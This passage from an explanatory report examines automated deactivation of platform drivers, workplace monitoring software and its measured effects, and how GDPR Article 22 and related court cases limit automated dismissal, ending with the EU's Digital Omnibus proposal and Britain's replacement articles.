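Platforms publish little about deactivation, so many of the figures come from surveys by groups that campaign for workers. Rideshare Drivers United ran its California survey with the Asian Law Caucus, a civil rights organisation. It also recruited workers for Human Rights Watch's Texas survey.

| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to July 2022 | December 2022 to March 2023 |
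| Sample | 810 Uber and Lyft drivers | 127 delivery and ride-hailing workers |
| Recruitment | The association's members and their contacts, community groups, Facebook adverts | Paid local workers using social media, and flyers at restaurants, supermarkets and airports |
| Deactivated at least once, even briefly | 66% | 31% (40 people) |
| Of those, given no reason | 30% | About a third |

Neither sample is random, as both reports acknowledge. The California figure is probably too high for drivers in general, because the survey went to members of an association that campaigns on deactivation, and people who have lost an account have more reason to answer. Driving was the main source of income for 81% of the sample. In a 2021 Pew Research Center poll covering all kinds of platform work, the comparable share was 31%. Full-time drivers have more chances to attract a complaint.

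The Texas sample could be biased in either direction. Workers with a grievance may have been more likely to scan the code on a flyer, but recruiters looking for people at restaurants and airports would have missed anyone the apps had already permanently cut off. Of the 1,028 people who opened the questionnaire, only 127 remained after the researchers removed ineligible, unreliable and fraudulent responses.

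Nearly half of the deactivated workers in Texas said the platform eventually cleared them. Human Rights Watch sees this as a sign of a high error rate, but these workers number fewer than 20. In California, only 10% of deactivated Uber drivers reported a successful appeal, and 40% said they did not have enough information on how to appeal. Among all deactivated drivers there, 18% said they had lost their car and 12% their home.

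The California survey also found that 69% of drivers of colour had been deactivated, compared with 57% of white drivers. Prejudiced ratings and complaints could explain this, and two-thirds of all the drivers reported bias from customers. But the organisers reached some Chinese- and Arabic-speaking drivers through separate community groups, so part of the gap may come from how they recruited drivers. *Driven Out By AI*, a survey of 727 American drivers by Action Center on Race and the Economy, criticises the appeals process. All of these drivers had been deactivated, so the survey cannot show how common deactivation is.

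The companies reject this kind of evidence. Lyft said that a survey by a New York drivers' group "isn't grounded in reality", according to Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*, and Uber said that it had permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its drivers in the city over half a year. The 66% figure from California isn't directly comparable, because it includes temporary suspensions and covers a driver's whole time on the apps. The deactivated drivers in California had worked for Uber for 4.5 years on average. A 2% risk every six months adds up to about 17% over that period, while at most 26% of the California sample had permanently lost an Uber account. The two sides may therefore disagree more about how many deactivations are justified than about how many occur.

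### Why a good detector flags innocent people

Suppose a platform has 100,000 drivers and 1% of them are committing fraud. Its software catches 95% of the fraudulent drivers and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent drivers | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Honest drivers | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,930 | 97,070 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,930 drivers flagged, 1,980, or about two-thirds, are innocent. The software still classifies 98% of all drivers correctly, and its vendor could truthfully advertise that figure. Most of the flags are wrong because there are 99 honest drivers for every fraudulent one, so even a small error rate among honest drivers produces many false alarms.

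The result depends on how common fraud is. If 10% of drivers were fraudulent, the same software would flag 9,500 guilty drivers and 1,800 innocent ones, so only 16% of those flagged would be innocent. If 1% were fraudulent, most flagged drivers would be guilty only if the false alarm rate were below about 0.96%. These rates are invented, and without the real ones nobody outside a company can tell how many of its suspensions are mistakes. But where fraud is rare, a flag is a poor reason to dismiss a driver without investigating first.

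### The platforms' case

If a passenger reports that a driver is drunk or has assaulted them, an app that waits a day for someone to investigate may send that driver several more passengers, some of them alone and at night. Uber says it restricts drivers' access to keep rides safe and reliable, and that doing so is "always a last resort". It also says that background check problems are the most common reason drivers lose access, and that its review process is "human-led", according to Entrepreneur's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Are Getting Kicked Off Their Driver Apps Spontaneously*.

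Identity checks have a similar purpose, since a background check is useless if someone else is driving. Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias* describes Uber's selfie check as a safety feature that the company introduced to meet its UK licensing requirements. Lyft adds that unnecessary deactivations hurt its business, which gives it some incentive to be careful, although less when new drivers are easy to find, as the former Flex managers said.

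Safety is a strong reason to suspend a driver immediately after a serious accusation, but it does not justify closing the account permanently before anyone has heard the driver's side. One California driver ordered a passenger out of the car for masturbating, then lost access to the app for ten days after the passenger complained of being forcibly removed. Other drivers told Rideshare Drivers United that the company had not wanted the dashcam footage they offered. Safety also does not explain automatic deactivation for low ratings, since an average of 4.5 does not indicate an emergency.

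Platforms also argue that they are too large for people to review every case. By 2021, 2.9 million people in the United States had downloaded the Flex app, and no human team could watch all their deliveries, but people would only need to review the cases that the software flags. In the example above, spending half an hour on each of the 2,930 flagged drivers would take 1,465 hours, less than a year's work for one full-time employee. If the software flagged that many every month, the platform would need about ten reviewers for its 100,000 drivers.

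Even with prompt reviews, some innocent drivers would lose income while they waited. Human Rights Watch recommends that platforms compensate workers for wages lost through mistaken deactivations. If each of the 1,980 innocent drivers lost a week's work at $100 a day, compensating them would cost about $1.4 million, or $14 for every driver on the platform.

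## What does office monitoring software record, and does monitoring work?

Office work is harder to count than parcels or trips. A lawyer may spend a whole day on one clause, and no scanner can measure its quality. Bossware therefore records what people do at their computers, and employers treat that activity as a sign of work.

| Data | What the software can record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
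| Keyboard and mouse | Keystrokes per minute, length of pauses | Reading, thinking, talking |
| Programs and websites | Minutes spent in each | Why the worker opened them |
| Screenshots and webcam photos | The screen or the worker's face every few minutes | Everything in between |
| Calls | Length, content, tone of voice | How difficult the caller's problem was |
| Email and chat | Number of messages, wording, tone | Whether the messages helped anyone |
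| Location | Position of a phone or badge | What the person did there |

Many employers bought monitoring software when their staff began working from home during the pandemic, and thousands still use it, according to Associated Press' *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026). Michele Molè, who researches employment law at the University of Groningen, told Scientific American that adding a monitoring app to a workplace can be as simple as downloading Spotify.

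### From keystrokes to a score

Many programs calculate idle time and a productivity score. Idle time begins when nobody has touched the keyboard or mouse for longer than a set threshold. At a French property company that the CNIL later fined, the threshold was between 3 and 15 minutes, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). The productivity score compares a worker's total working time with the time they spend in programs and websites that someone has classified as productive beforehand.

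Suppose a worker named Maya reviews leases from home for eight hours. Her employer's software counts any pause longer than three minutes as idle time, including the first three minutes.

| What Maya does | Minutes | What the software records |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and edits documents | 200 | Productive |
| Answers email and chat messages | 90 | Productive |
| Looks up a landlord on a news site | 30 | Unproductive |
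| Reads a lease on screen, scrolling every ten minutes | 70 | Idle |
| Talks to a client on the phone | 45 | Idle |
| Works out a clause on paper | 25 | Idle |
| Makes coffee | 20 | Idle |

Maya's score is 290 / 480, or 60%, although she worked for 460 of the 480 minutes. If the employer raised the threshold to 15 minutes, her time on the lease would count as productive and her score would rise to 360 / 480, or 75%. With a minimum score of 70%, her job could depend on this setting, which she may never have seen.

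Screenshots would correct some of this, since a manager could see the lease on her screen. But during the phone call she would still seem to be away from her desk, and someone would have to review the screenshots. Taking one every ten minutes for each member of a team of 20 produces 960 in an eight-hour day.

The score is also easy to fake. A colleague of Maya's could open a spreadsheet, attach a "mouse jiggler" that keeps the cursor moving, and score 100% while away from the desk.

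### Messages, voices and faces

Newer tools use AI to judge how people communicate as well as how much. Software can now log the tone of workers' written messages (beSpacific, *Your boss is watching*) and the tone and pitch of their conversations with customers (Knowable Magazine, *Your boss is watching you*, 2026). In February 2026 Burger King announced Patty, a chatbot in employees' headsets that tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you, and also alerts staff when a soda fountain is running low. Privacy Guides' *Burger King is Rolling Out AI in Employees’ Headsets* (2026) objects that companies sell such tools as improving efficiency without considering the harm to employees' well-being.

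Software can check for the word "please" fairly easily, but it is much less reliable at inferring mood, because a flat voice may come from boredom, a head cold or a long shift. The EU has banned most emotion inference at work.

Employers can also use the recordings to train AI agents. In April 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook, began monitoring its employees' computer activity extensively for this purpose, according to *Employee Monitoring and Your New AI Supervisor* (Arnet, 2026). After employees protested, Meta added some limits, including 30-minute breaks from surveillance. Logs collected to train an agent could later be used to rate employees, unless the company rules that out.

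Outside companies may also receive the data. Researchers from Vanderbilt, Northeastern and Berkeley tested nine widely used platforms, including Hubstaff and Time Doctor 2, for *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026). They signed up as an employer, then logged in as a worker and captured what the apps sent out. The Associated Press reports that all nine shared names, email addresses or other identifying data with outside companies, and the researchers documented 121 instances involving firms such as Facebook, Google and Microsoft. The apps also sent data on workers' online activity to 145 outside domains, including one belonging to the Russian search company Yandex. Three of the nine could track a worker's precise location while the app was in the background or the worker was off the clock.

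### When monitoring costs people their jobs

The best-known mass dismissal based on office data was at Xsolla, which handles payments for online games. In August 2021 its founder and chief executive, Aleksandr Agapitov, emailed about 150 people, most of them in the Russian city of Perm. He wrote that his "big data team" had analysed their activity in Jira (which tracks tasks), Confluence (which holds shared documents), Gmail, chats, documents and dashboards, and had tagged them as "unengaged and unproductive employees" (translated in Game World Observer, 2021). The Bell's *Top tech company uses AI to fire 30% of workforce* puts the number at 147 out of roughly 500 staff, and reports that staff had not known the scoring system existed.

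Agapitov's list contains no tool for writing or storing code. A programmer who wrote code all day and rarely updated Jira might therefore have looked absent, unless the team also checked something he did not mention.

At a press conference, Agapitov said the layoffs happened because Xsolla was no longer growing by 40%, Game World Observer reports. The data analysis therefore seems to have been used to choose whom to dismiss, not to decide whether layoffs were needed. It is unclear whether anyone reviewed each case individually beforehand. A later interview with Forbes Russia suggested that 60 of the people contacted might stay, according to PocketGamer.biz. If all 60 did, Xsolla would have reversed about 40% of its choices. One dismissed programmer sued in Perm for reinstatement, lost salary and a million rubles in damages, according to WN Hub.

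In May 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen people in its wealth- and investment-management unit after reviewing allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to look busy. The reason appears in disclosures to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024). The bank said that it "does not tolerate unethical behavior".

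Pringle (2024), in *Wells Fargo has fired a bunch of employees*, points out that the filings do not explain how the employees faked their activity, for how long, or whether they were at home. It is also not known whether they were neglecting their work or had finished it and wanted to avoid looking idle. Wells Fargo dismissed them for deception after a review, so this is not a case of automated dismissal. But it does show a weakness of activity scores, because the people the employer most wants to catch also have the most reason to fake them.

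Workers can also lose their jobs for refusing to be monitored. In a lawsuit reported in October 2026, Glennis Von Sander-Timinski alleges that Sutherland Healthcare Solutions dismissed her on 8 September after she objected to Sentinel AI, software that would photograph her through her webcam about every three minutes, or about 160 times in an eight-hour day. She had worked remotely since 2018 with good reviews, according to Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026). Her doctor asked the company to take fewer photos because the monitoring was worsening her anxiety and lupus. The lawsuit claims that Sutherland told her to accept the software, make a six-hour round trip to the office every day, or lose her job.

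Her claim rests on New Jersey's disability discrimination law, which requires employers to make reasonable accommodations. A colleague without a disability who had the same objection could not have used that argument.

In many cases nobody can say how much monitoring contributed to a worker losing their job. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist, told the Associated Press that her employer tracked her calls and appointments and questioned in evaluations why she took so long with patients. She often needed interpreters. She went on medical leave and says she then lost her job. Arianna Anaya, who taught writing at a college, found that an administrator was reading her comments on students' essays. A colleague then criticised her casual tone, and a few months later the college did not renew her contract, according to the Associated Press's *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know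 the ways* (2026). Anaya does not know why. Workers can hardly contest a score or a log if their employer never has to reveal whether it influenced the decision.

### What regulators have stopped

In Britain, Serco Leisure used facial recognition at 38 leisure centres to check when employees arrived and left, and paid them accordingly. Two of the centres also scanned fingerprints. In February 2024 the data protection regulator, the ICO (2024), ordered the company and its partner organisations to stop, and to destroy any data they had no legal duty to keep, within three months. The order covered more than 2,000 employees.

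The ICO objected to Serco scanning employees' faces to record attendance, though not to recording attendance itself. It said that ID cards or fobs would be less intrusive and that Serco had failed to show why it needed the scans. Serco had also presented the scans as a requirement for getting paid and had not offered staff a clear alternative. The regulator thought employees were unlikely to feel able to refuse, given the imbalance of power.

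The CNIL fined the French property company only €40,000 in December 2024, but its decision dealt directly with activity scores. The lawyer Botchorichvili, in *France*, identifies the software as Time Doctor. According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), it detected idle time from the mouse and keyboard, and the company could dock a worker's pay for that time unless the worker justified it or made it up. Under this rule, Maya could lose a third of her day's pay for her 160 idle minutes. The software also measured productivity from the programs and websites workers used, and took screenshots at intervals that managers set for each person.

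The CNIL found that the monitoring interfered disproportionately with employees' rights and therefore had no legal basis under the GDPR. It also found that the company had told staff too little, had not assessed the risks beforehand, and had let several people share one administrator login, so nobody could trace who had looked at the data. Office cameras continuously recorded sound and video, even during breaks, supposedly to prevent theft.

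According to HR Policy Global's *GDPR*, the company said in its defence that the measures had lasted only 11 weeks and that it had explained the software to employees orally. Arthur Cox says the company used the software from September 2021 to October 2022. The regulator considered the company's small size and finances when it set the fine.

A year later, the Conseil d'État allowed Amazon to record scanner pauses of more than ten minutes, so French law does not forbid every measure of idle time. The cases may differ because an idle scanner in a warehouse is better evidence that work has stopped than a still mouse in an office. It may also matter that the property company combined idle-time tracking with screenshots and pay cuts.

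### Why employers monitor

Employers have good reasons to monitor staff besides making them work faster, including security and legal compliance. A log can reveal that an employee copied the whole customer database the night before joining a competitor, which the employer might otherwise never discover. American brokers must keep and supervise their staff's business messages, and EU countries must require employers to have a system for measuring daily working hours. Workers can also use reliable records of their hours to prove unpaid overtime.

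Employers who pay by the hour also want to know that employees are working those hours. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) summarises the economic argument for monitoring, which comes from agency theory. An employer cannot specify every detail of a job, so the employee has some freedom over how to do it and may use that freedom to do as little as possible. Monitoring shows the employer more of what the employee does, so the theory predicts that it will improve performance.

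Supporters also argue that monitoring makes evaluation fairer. A manager may favour people who sit nearby, share his interests or talk a lot in meetings. A record of how many claims each person settled gives a quiet employee who works from home evidence of what they have done. This is a strong argument for recording results that matter to the job, but a much weaker one for recording keystrokes, because a lawyer who types faster isn't necessarily a better lawyer.

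None of these reasons requires software to dismiss anyone. A security log can prompt an investigation, and a time record can help settle a pay dispute, while a person makes the decision. The claim that monitoring raises performance is the most direct argument for scores and targets, and researchers have tested it many times.

### What the meta-analyses found

In a meta-analysis, Siegel and colleagues pooled 233 results published between 1986 and 2022, from 70 separate samples of people. They measured each relationship as a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two things are unrelated.

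| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Counterproductive behaviour means breaking an organisation's rules or working against its aims, for example by slacking off or wasting its resources. Monitored workers showed slightly more of this behaviour, although monitoring is supposed to reduce it.

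These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means that roughly 55 or 56 in every 100 monitored workers have above-average stress, compared with 44 or 45 in every 100 unmonitored workers. The performance result is more striking because the researchers had expected a benefit. They registered that prediction before starting, partly because an earlier meta-analysis, Backhaus (2019), had found one. Instead, monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with both quantity and quality of work.

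The studies have serious limits. Half date from 2009 or earlier, long before software could evaluate a conversation. In one laboratory experiment, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which is very different from working under a webcam for years. The link between monitoring and stress was stronger in real workplaces (0.16) than in laboratories (0.00). However, most of the workplace studies compared people who were already monitored with people who weren't, so monitoring may not be the cause. Call centres, for example, monitor heavily but are also stressful for other reasons.

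Surveys have the same problem. The American Psychological Association found in 2023 that 56% of monitored workers typically felt tense or stressed at work, but as Tech Times UK notes, this does not show that monitoring caused the stress. A Canadian study of 3,508 workers suggests how it could, linking surveillance to distress through greater job pressure, less autonomy and a sense of lost privacy.

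König, who co-wrote the 2022 meta-analysis, reviewed the research again in 2025 and still found little evidence that monitoring improves performance. He told Knowable Magazine that monitoring "isn't going to matter as much as employers assume". Because he worked on both, the newer review updates the earlier one but doesn't independently confirm it.

Monitoring's average effect on performance is zero, but Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between −0.21 and 0.19, so some employers would gain from monitoring and others would lose.

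### Where monitoring helped and where it backfired

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) found that theft fell and sales rose when restaurants installed software to detect theft by staff. For example, a waiter might cancel a drink on the bill after the customer has paid cash for it, and keep the money. The study covered 392 restaurants belonging to five companies. They adopted the software at different times, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with those that did not yet. The gains came mainly from existing staff changing their behaviour, rather than from thieves leaving. A waiter who can no longer steal has more reason to earn tips by selling and serving well.

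Monitoring also seems to have helped some call centres. In one of two field studies in *The Invisible Eye*, call quality was higher when employees were assessed more often. The study compared more monitoring with less, so it does not show how employees would have performed without any. Siegel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gosnell and colleagues (2020) in which airline captains saved fuel, especially when they had a specific limit to meet.

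Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) found that being watched by managers lowered workers' output at a mobile phone factory in China. Workers had worked out faster ways to assemble phones, but hid them when managers were watching, because explaining a departure from the official method was more trouble than following it. When Bernstein put curtains around some production lines, their output rose by 10 to 15%. The study covered factory workers watched by managers, not office workers monitored by software. Bossware could still have a similar effect if it penalises a worker for trying an unfamiliar program or spending an hour away from the keyboard to find a better method.

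These results suggest that monitoring works best when the employer records something close to what it wants, such as honest bills, good calls or lower fuel use. The factory's managers already knew how many phones each line produced, and watching how people made them hindered the work. Office activity scores have the same weakness because they count things like keystrokes, which few employers want for their own sake.

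### Purpose, transparency and control

How an employer monitors also affects the results, though the evidence here is thinner. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored more openly and less invasively. They also found that monitoring without an explicit purpose did not increase performance. When employers state a purpose, workers can judge the tool against it. A courier may accept a location tracker that helps an ambulance find her after a crash, but resent the same tracker when her manager uses it to time her lunch.

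Siegel and colleagues could not confirm that the purpose of monitoring affects how it relates to job satisfaction. The correlation between monitoring and satisfaction was −0.17 when nobody explained the monitoring and −0.09 when the stated aim was performance, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. There were too few studies of monitoring meant to help workers develop, the kind that employers' advisers most often recommend.

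The results on targets matter more for automated dismissal. Where workers had a performance target, the correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.25, compared with −0.08 where they had none. The correlation between monitoring and performance was close to zero both with targets (−0.01) and without them (−0.02). Feedback from the monitoring system also correlated with lower satisfaction (−0.31) and higher stress (0.27). Its correlation with performance was 0.05, but the range of uncertainty included zero. A system that shows workers a score and threatens them with dismissal below a minimum combines targets with feedback. The example of the airline captains shows that a target can work, but their target was for fuel, which an airline can measure directly.

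Telling workers about monitoring lets them point out its errors, whether or not it helps morale. Xsolla's staff could not correct a scoring system they had never heard of. Maya knows about hers, so she could at least tell her manager that she spends much of her day reading and on the phone. But knowing about the system is not enough if she has no power to change the record.

In theory, giving employees some control should help. On one standard account of stress, which Siegel and colleagues cite, high demands do lasting harm when people have little autonomy to deal with them, and monitoring can both increase the demands and reduce the autonomy. Meta's 30-minute breaks give employees a little control over when the company records them. Letting Maya label her phone call and paper notes as work would give her control over how that time is counted, and would raise her score from 60% to 75%. A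 dishonest colleague could also label an afternoon off as work, so a manager would still have to check some entries and look at what each employee had produced.

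## What does Article 22 of the GDPR forbid?

If Maya worked in the EU, she could rely on Article 22 of the GDPR as well as her manager's goodwill. Since May 2018, it has restricted the decisions that software may make about people on its own. It protects anyone whose personal data a company processes, so it covers contractors as well as employees. It also covers simple software like the program that scored Dana, even if no one would call it AI.

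Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right therefore applies only when there is a decision, software makes it alone, and the consequences are serious. GDPR.eu publishes the full text as *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*.

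Dismissal easily meets Article 22's threshold of seriousness. It ends a contract, which is a legal effect, and a deactivated courier loses income, which is at least similarly significant. Smaller decisions are harder to classify. Losing one shift may not matter much, but if a driver's ranking leads to a few fewer trips every day, the lost fares could add up to a large part of the driver's pay.

The weak point is the word "solely". *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, the ICO's guidance on the old British version of the article, defined a solely automated process as one that is "totally automated". Read literally, that definition would let an employer avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve". The EU's data protection regulators rejected this reading in guidelines from 2018, which said that a token gesture is not enough and that the reviewer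 must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But guidelines do not bind courts, and an outsider can rarely see what a reviewer did.

Employers also have an incentive to add a token reviewer. If a supervisor who approves forty dismissal letters in a morning counts as human involvement, Dana loses the protection of Article 22, including the right to contest the decision.

### The exceptions and the safeguards

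A company may let software decide alone in three situations. None of them fits dismissal well.

| Exception | Could it cover an automated dismissal? |
|---|---|
| The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person | Rarely, since managers have always been able to dismiss people themselves |
| EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights | Only if a country passed such a law |
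| The person has given explicit consent | Rarely, since few workers feel free to refuse their employer |

The first exception is the platforms' best chance, because they can argue that they have too many workers to manage by hand. But Uber cut off only a small number of European drivers over low ratings in 2021, which weakens that argument.

Even where the contract or consent exception applies, the company must provide safeguards. At a minimum, the worker has the right to give their side, contest the decision and have a person step in. All of this may happen after the software has acted, so the exceptions allow a company to automate a decision as long as the worker can appeal it.

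The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records, union membership and the biometric data used in face recognition. Software may not base a significant decision on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. An app that automatically closed an account after a failed selfie check would have to meet one of these conditions.

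### When a score counts as the decision

Many employers buy scores from an outside company and have a separate department act on them, which makes it hard to say where the decision happens. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, dealt with this problem in a case about credit. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* describes the judgment, which came more than five years after the GDPR took effect, as the first to determine the article's scope.

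SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a low score to a loan applicant known as OQ, and a bank had refused the loan. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court noted that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. A contrary ruling would have left a gap in applicants' legal protection, because SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, could have said it had decided nothing, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

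The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies without anyone invoking it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. Some lawyers had read the word "right" in the article to mean a right that people must claim, so that a company could automate a decision until someone objected. Under the court's ruling, a company that sends an unlawful automated dismissal breaks the law even if the worker never complains.

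The ruling expressly covers scores used to "terminate a contractual relationship", so it fits dismissal well. Suppose an outside company calculates Dana's score of 73.5, and her employer dismisses nearly everyone who stays below 75 for three weeks. The score would probably count as the decision, even though a supervisor signs the dismissal letters. The argument should be at least as strong if the employer calculated the score itself, because the same company would be both scoring and dismissing her.

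The CJEU did not specify how heavily someone must rely on a score before they "draw strongly" on it. If supervisors confirm 95 of every 100 recommendations, they may be approving them blindly, or the software may usually be right. A court would need to know what the supervisors looked at, how long they took and why they rejected the other five.

### What the company must explain

Workers can challenge an automated decision only if they can find out how the software reached it. Article 15 of the GDPR guarantees them "meaningful information about the logic involved" only for decisions covered by Article 22. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU explained what companies must provide.

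An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to a CJEU press release, the explanation given to the customer must enable them to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. It does not have to disclose the algorithm, and a page of formulas would not satisfy the court because most people could not understand it.

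The judges suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. Dana's company might tell her that she would have stayed above 75 that week with 9.4 calls an hour instead of 9, or with a customer rating of 68 instead of 60. She could then point out that her callers' flood claims easily account for the missing 0.4 calls. If the company told her only that her performance was below the required standard, she would have nothing specific to dispute.

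Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, they must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure, so the worker may never see some of the material.

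### The Uber and Ola drivers

The most important employment cases under Article 22 come from Amsterdam, where a group of British drivers and one Portuguese driver sued Uber and the Indian ride-hailing company Ola. They could sue there because both companies had Dutch businesses that handled drivers' data. James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam led the action, according to UK Human Rights Blog (2021). A month earlier, they had won a UK Supreme Court case over Uber drivers' employment rights.

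In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court gave three judgments. Ola lost on one important point, and the court ordered it to explain the logic of the software that automatically deducted money from drivers' earnings. van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) note that no Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation before. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said he knew of no earlier case in which a court had found that workers were subject to automated decisions under Article 22.

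Uber mostly won. It had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, but told the court that software only flagged suspicious activity, which a specialist team then investigated, and that at least two team members had to agree before it closed an account. The court accepted this and held that the decisions were not "solely" automated. It also held that the system matching drivers with passengers did not affect drivers significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

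The same court reached the opposite result in another case that spring. It ordered Uber to reinstate drivers whom an algorithm had dismissed, and treated the dismissals as solely automated, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). But Uber had not appeared, so the court gave a default judgment without testing the drivers' claims against Uber's evidence.

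The drivers appealed against the March judgments, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely agreed with them. In the deactivation case, it found that Uber's human reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation used by Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had told the drivers, without any personal contact, that they had committed fraud. Uber also had not shown what qualifications its reviewers had or how they could influence the outcome. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* treats the ruling as a guide to what genuine human involvement requires.

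The two courts applied the same article to the same reviewers, but the first relied on Uber's description of the process, while the second expected Uber to prove that the reviewers affected the outcome. If workers must instead prove that the reviewers had no effect, they have little chance of succeeding, because the company holds all the records.

The appeal court also took a broader view of which decisions Article 22 covers. It found that Uber and Ola were making automated decisions when they assigned rides, set prices, rated drivers and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. A driver's income depends on all of these, even if any single trip has little effect on it.

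The companies therefore had to tell drivers the main criteria their software used and the role these played, so that drivers could check whether the decisions were correct. According to Eurofound, the court did not let the companies withhold relevant information as a trade secret. This is stricter than the CJEU's later approach, under which a regulator or judge weighs each claim of secrecy.

Uber did not fully comply. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports that in October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties to two drivers, one British and one Portuguese, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. But the appeal was about access to information, so winning it did not in itself restore anyone's account. The drivers had been in court for more than two years to learn why they had lost their work.

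### The proposal to rewrite the article

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It would rewrite the first two paragraphs of Article 22, as the text reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) shows:

| | Wording in force | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A person has "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision | A decision "may be based solely on automated processing", but only under an exception |
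| Contract exception | The decision must be necessary for the contract | The same, "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" |
| Law and consent exceptions | Allowed | Allowed |
| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to respond and a right to contest | Unchanged |

The first change may matter less than it seems, since under SCHUFA the right is already a prohibition with exceptions. But the new version would begin with what companies may do, which could lead courts to read the exceptions more broadly.

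The change to the contract exception matters more for dismissal. A worker can currently argue that automation was not necessary because a manager could have made the decision, but that argument would fail under the proposal. The company would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract, and workers would keep their right to a human review afterwards.

The Commission argues that the change would provide legal certainty. A person could make almost any decision that software makes, so the contract exception would rarely apply if "necessary" were read strictly. For example, an online lender may approve small loans in seconds, and its customers want a quick answer and can go elsewhere if refused. A dismissed worker, however, gains little from a fast decision and has much more to lose from a mistake.

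Critics of the package include European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's "key safeguards" against harmful automated decisions. Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that a European Trade Union Institute study found the package would weaken workers' data protection rights.

Another proposed change could matter as much to workers as the new Article 22. The Commission wants to let companies refuse requests for personal data that people make "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The Amsterdam drivers used requests for their data to find out why they had lost their work. Under the new rule, a company could argue that a dismissed driver wanted the data as evidence for an employment claim.

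The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, at first resisted the changes to Article 22. Its February draft removed them, which EDRi welcomed in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). But the Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), included the article again. It restored the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions, but its explanatory notes still appeared to let companies automate a decision that a person could make. If so, workers would keep the article's opening words but lose the argument about necessity. The May draft also replaced the Commission's limit on data requests with a narrower one aimed at abusive intent.

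Some supporters of reform think the Council has weakened the package too much. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that the Council's approach to the privacy changes gives more power to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and its wording may differ from the May draft. Talks between the institutions can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In *Ranking*, the campaign group noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament had proposed to the privacy parts of the package. As of December 2026, the original Article 22 is still in force.

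### Britain's change

Britain has gone further than the Commission proposes. It kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* shows these alongside the EU version.

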